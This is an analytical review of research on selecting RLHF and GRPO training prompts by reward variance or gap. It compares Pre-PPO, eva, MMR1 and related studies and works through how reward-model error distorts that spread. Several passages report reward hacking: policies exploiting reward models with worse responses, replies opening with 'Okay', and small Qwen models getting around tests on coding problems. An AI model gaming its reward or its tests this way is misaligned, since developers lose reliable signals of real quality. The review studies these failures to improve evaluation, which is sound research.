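In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) changed the prompts used to train two ByteDance models, with about 25 and 150 billion parameters, by proximal policy optimization (PPO). Adding five million new prompts to an existing million brought no improvement. To find out why, they examined the scores from their reward model, which compared each response with a reference answer and gave 0.5 if the two were equally good. Responses to about 90% of the new prompts scored above 0.5. When the researchers read the high-scoring responses, they found that many were worse than the reference and had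 exploited the reward model, and that the exploitation was more severe at higher scores.

The selection method, Pre-PPO, normalizes the new prompts' scores from that first run within each domain, then keeps the 10% of prompts with the lowest scores. It selects prompts by the level of their reward rather than by how much reward varies between responses to the same prompt. It adds the selected prompts to the original million and trains again.

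The baseline is PPO on the original million prompts, and the in-house test set covers eight skills. On the harder version of the test, Pre-PPO alone raised the large model's overall score from 34.0 to 35.1. Pre-PPO combined with training on coding and math first raised it to 35.4. Human raters also scored the combined method higher than the baseline, 67.6 to 64.4, but they did not evaluate Pre-PPO alone. The large model used prompts selected with the small one, so the selection seems to transfer between policies of different sizes.

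The experiments did not include a comparison with a random 10% of the new prompts. Keeping 20% or 50% instead of 10% made the results worse, which suggests that the scores identify better prompts, but it also changed how many new prompts entered the mix. The finding seems to conflict with that of Xiao and colleagues, who got worse DPO policies from prompts with low mean rewards. One possible reason is that a score measured against a reference answer is more meaningful than a raw score. The studies also used different training algorithms and model sizes.

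Shen and colleagues also provide indirect evidence about reward gaps. They sampled five responses to each prompt and measured the largest edit distance between any two, which is roughly how much one must change to become the other. On tasks without a known answer, such as creative writing and role-play, the reward model gave clearly different scores only when the responses differed a lot in wording. Automatic checkers, and the reward model when it had a correct answer to compare with, could also distinguish nearly identical responses.

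Pre-PPO tended to drop creative prompts whose responses differed a lot. Shen and colleagues argue that learning such coarse differences early makes it harder to learn finer ones later. If they are right, ranking creative prompts by reward gap would favour the prompts that Pre-PPO drops. They didn't test this, and edit distance is a rough measure of how much responses differ.

*Scalable Reinforcement Post-Training Beyond Static Human Prompts* (Ye, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to selecting prompts by reward spread. Its method, eva, writes variations on prompts with large reward differences, measured in the RLHF version as the best reward among a prompt's responses minus the average. With RLOO on a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, eva raised the win rate on Arena-Hard from 52.6% with ordinary training to 62.4%. Part of this large gain may come from the new prompts rather than from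 the selection.

An ablation with DPO compares ways of choosing which prompts to rewrite:

| Prompts favoured for rewriting | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|
| None in particular | 57.5% |
| High reward variance | 54.8% |
| High mean reward | 58.5% |
| Large gap between best and worst | 60.1% |
| Large gap between best and average | 60.0% |
| Small gap between best and worst | 52.3% |

Selecting prompts by gap worked well, but selecting them by variance did worse than selecting with no preference. This is hard to explain, because gap and variance usually rank prompts in much the same order. Some of the difference may be noise, or rewriting may amplify small differences in which prompts the method picks. Without rewriting, further training on prompts selected by gap raised the score from 51.6% after the first round of DPO to 55.3% or 56.1%, depending on the version. There was no matching run on a random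 subset.

*Rufus-Air* (2026), a recipe for training an open language model, compares prompt sources using one public Skywork reward model. Prompts from HelpSteer3 cover more varied tasks than those from HH-RLHF, but the reward model had trouble scoring the responses reliably. With the HelpSteer3 prompts, the reward rose slowly, and scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse. The final run used HH-RLHF. A developer choosing prompts should therefore consider how reliably the reward model scores the responses, as well as how large the reward gaps are.

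None of these three studies ranks a fixed pool of prompts by the spread of a preference model's scores, trains with RLHF on the top-ranked prompts, and compares the result with training on randomly selected prompts at the same budget. Experiments on reasoning tasks come closer to this design.

### Variance-aware sampling in MMR1

*MMR1* trains models on math and logic problems with images, using GRPO and 0-or-1 rewards. Its sampler gives each prompt two scores. The *outcome variance score* is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of correct responses. The *trajectory diversity score* measures how much the responses differ in wording. The main runs combine the two scores with weights of 80% and 20%, respectively. Half of each batch is drawn in proportion to the combined score, and the other half is drawn at random.

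The justification for the second score contains a mistake. The paper splits the reward variance into a part within each line of reasoning and a part between lines, and uses $p(1-p)$ to estimate only the first part. But for a 0-or-1 reward, $p(1-p)$ is already the whole variance. Varied reasoning also doesn't guarantee any variance, since eight different routes to the same correct answer all get a reward of 1. It may still be useful, for example as a hint that the policy could fail on a later attempt.

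The progress theorem, whose main assumption the earlier discussion of gradients questioned, states that one small step on a prompt raises its expected reward by at least

$$\frac{\eta\, c_{\min}}{4}\, \mathrm{Var}(r), \qquad \text{provided that } \eta \le \frac{c_{\min}}{4 L \Gamma}$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, $L$ is an upper bound on the curvature of the objective, and $\Gamma$ is the average squared length of $\nabla \log \pi$. The constant $c_{\min}$ limits both the step size and the gain, so the largest improvement the theorem can guarantee is $c_{\min}^2\, \mathrm{Var}(r) / (16 L \Gamma)$. If $c_{\min}$ is tiny, as it may well be for a language model, the guaranteed improvement is too small to be useful.

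In the main comparison, a 3-billion-parameter model averaged 51.8 on five benchmarks with ordinary GRPO and 52.9 with variance-aware sampling, which raised all five scores by 0.7 to 1.7 points. The ablations are less encouraging. Averages across fifteen sampler settings ranged from 50.9 to 52.3, and only four beat ordinary GRPO's 51.8. This comparison is rough because the ablations used settings that needed less compute, and their table has no row for purely random sampling as a direct baseline. Drawing half of the batch by score gave the same average as drawing all of it, 51.7. In a plot of validation accuracy that does include random sampling, the variance-aware runs learned faster and reached higher final accuracy.

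The sampler also requires a lot of compute. As described, it generates 32 new responses to each of about 15,000 prompts every 35 steps, or about 480,000 responses per refresh. MoPPS, METIS and Pilot-Commit all produce their estimates with much less compute.

*Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) has a better control. Its method predicts the success rate of each of 24 candidate prompts and trains on the 8 closest to one half. This helped two of six models, and both gains held up with new random seeds. On those two models, the control, which picked 8 of the same 24 prompts at random, did no better than ordinary GRPO, so the gain came from which prompts the method chose. The other four models showed no gain, which suggests that the benefit depends on the policy and the prompt pool even when rewards are reliable.

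### Why spread means less under a learned reward

With a sound automatic check, any spread in the rewards means that some responses are right and others wrong. A reward model's score $r$ also contains an error $e$ on top of the response's true quality $q$, so

$$\mathrm{Var}(r) = \mathrm{Var}(q) + \mathrm{Var}(e) + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(q, e)$$

and a ranking by reward variance rewards all three terms.

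Suppose the true quality of responses has a variance of 1 on every prompt, and the reward model's errors are independent of quality. The error variance is 0.2 on half of the prompts and 3 on the other half, so the reward variances are 1.2 and 4. Selecting the half with the higher reward variance therefore selects the prompts on which the reward model is less accurate. The correlation between score and quality is 0.50 on the selected prompts, compared with 0.91 on the discarded ones. When GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, the useful part of each advantage is smaller in the same proportion, at 0.50 compared with 0.91.

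Errors of this size are realistic. The most accurate of Razin and colleagues' five trained reward models correctly ranked 66% of response pairs sampled from the policy. If the scores are roughly normal, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.48 with the true reward, so only about 23% of the variance in the model's scores reflected real differences. The policy still improved. Independent errors partly cancel across prompts, while the effects of real quality differences add up.

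Errors that the reward model makes on every prompt don't cancel out. If it overrates long responses on every prompt, for example, every update pushes the policy towards longer responses. Both *Rufus-Air* and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes the training of an open-weight model, subtract a length penalty from the reward.

The Beam team also found that the size of a gap can depend on how the score is obtained from the reward model. Its reward model is a language model that compares each response with a fixed anchor response, and using the verdicts from these comparisons as rewards worked best. When the model scored responses one at a time, the scores for a group spanned only about a quarter of the available range. When the team used the raw preference scores behind the verdicts, responses that were barely better than the anchor, or no better, got almost the maximum reward.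 A gap predictor trained on those raw scores would have learned to predict differences that didn't exist.

### When more reward means worse responses

Experiments by Baldo and colleagues show how far reward and quality can diverge. They compared training on a reward model alone with training on the same model plus penalties, which a second language model wrote whenever it detected an exploit by the policy. The table includes their second task, clinical counselling, where the reward model was trained on psychologists' preferences.

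| Task and training | Reward-model score, late in training | Outside benchmark, best checkpoint | Outside benchmark, late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model only | 1.00 | 3.69 | 3.39 |
| Counselling, with penalties | 0.92 | 3.92 | 3.84 |
| Writing, reward model only | 12.19 | 58.9 | 56.0 |
| Writing, with penalties | 10.93 | 62.1 | 60.8 |

On both tasks, the policy with the lower reward gave the better responses. In counselling, the share of replies that opened with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60% when nothing penalized that opening.

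Selecting prompts by reward variance could speed up reward hacking. Suppose an exploit adds $b$ points to a response's score without making it any better, and the policy uses it in a share $p$ of its responses to a prompt. The exploit then contributes $b^2 p(1-p)$ to the reward variance. For a bonus of 4 points, that is 0.3 when 2% of the responses use the exploit and 4 when half of them do. A developer who keeps re-measuring the variance would therefore train most on prompts where about half of the responses use the exploit. Once every response uses it, its contribution drops to zero and the mean reward is high, so the policy appears to have mastered the prompt.

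None of these studies directly tests this with preference models, but something similar happens with faulty automatic checks. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) collected 325 runs in which small Qwen models learned to solve programming problems whose tests they could get around. Passing by cheating earned the same reward as a real solution. If the policy never solves a problem but passes by cheating half the time, the reward variance is at its maximum, while the variance in actual correctness is zero.

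The choice and order of prompts mattered a lot in those runs. The researchers measured the step at which half of all responses cheated. Orderings they picked with a simulator delayed that step by 96.6% on average, compared with four simpler orderings of the same problems. Putting easy problems first made it come earlier than many of the alternatives did, perhaps because the model solves fewer of the hard problems left for later, so cheating has less competition from correct solutions. Sampling more responses per prompt also made it come earlier. Deng and colleagues could estimate which prompts did most to spread cheating to others, and these weren't simply the ones with the most common failures. Removing a few such prompts may help more than ranking prompts by average reward spread.

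Some checks would miss the problem:

- Scoring held-out prompts with the training reward model shows whether the policy generalizes, but the model will overrate the same things there.
- Picking the best of several responses with the reward model puts less pressure on it than training does. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), three kinds of reward model did about equally well at this. When a larger, separate reward model judged policies trained with PPO, two of the three had led to a quick decline.

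The evaluation has to use a source of judgment other than the reward model, applied to the trained policy's own responses throughout the run. For the Beam model, this was a private arena of pairwise comparisons. With the first version of the recipe, the arena score peaked early and then collapsed as the policy exploited the reward model. The developers also checked the arena's predicted win rate over a rival model, 56.5%, against human raters, who gave 56.3%.

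The most informative test of prompt selection compares policies at equal reward. This means training one policy on high-gap prompts and another on random prompts, then comparing checkpoints with the same reward-model score on a common set of prompts. If people prefer the policy trained on random prompts, more of the other policy's reward came from the reward model's mistakes. Comparing the policies after equal numbers of training steps can't show this, because one may have moved further from its starting point.

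### Faster training or a better final policy

Most of the theory behind selecting prompts with a large reward spread is about how fast the policy improves, not how good it ends up. Faster improvement simply helps when the reward can't be exploited, but with a flawed reward the policy may both reach its best point and start to decline sooner.

Suppose true quality peaks at step 100 with random prompts, and selecting high-gap prompts makes the policy follow the same quality curve twice as fast. At step 50 the high-gap policy is at its peak and well ahead. By step 150 it is well behind, even though the two policies' best checkpoints are equally good. An experiment that reports only one of these steps would give a misleading picture of selection.

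*Prompt Replay* (Baroian and Berger, 2026) provides evidence mainly about how fast models learn. Its method reuses math prompts with a success rate near one half, and accuracy rose faster at the start of training. Baroian and Berger also warn against testing prompt selection on Qwen2.5-Math alone, because that model can improve even when the rewards are spurious. A selection method may then appear to work even though the prompts it picked made no difference.

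Pre-PPO shows the opposite pattern, producing a better policy without training it any faster. In the smaller model, it did about as well as ordinary training for the first 2,000 steps. The baseline then plateaued, while Pre-PPO kept improving until step 4,000. This fits the explanation that its prompts were harder to exploit.

The kind of reward also affects how long training stays useful. In Shen and colleagues' runs, performance on tasks with automatic checkers improved throughout training. Performance on tasks scored by a reward model improved until about step 2,800 when the model had known answers, but only until about step 2,100 when it didn't. A developer who selects high-gap prompts for tasks scored without known answers should expect performance to peak earlier and should evaluate more often. The developer should compare high-gap selection with random selection on the best score on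 the outside evaluation and the total compute needed to reach it, including the compute used for selection.
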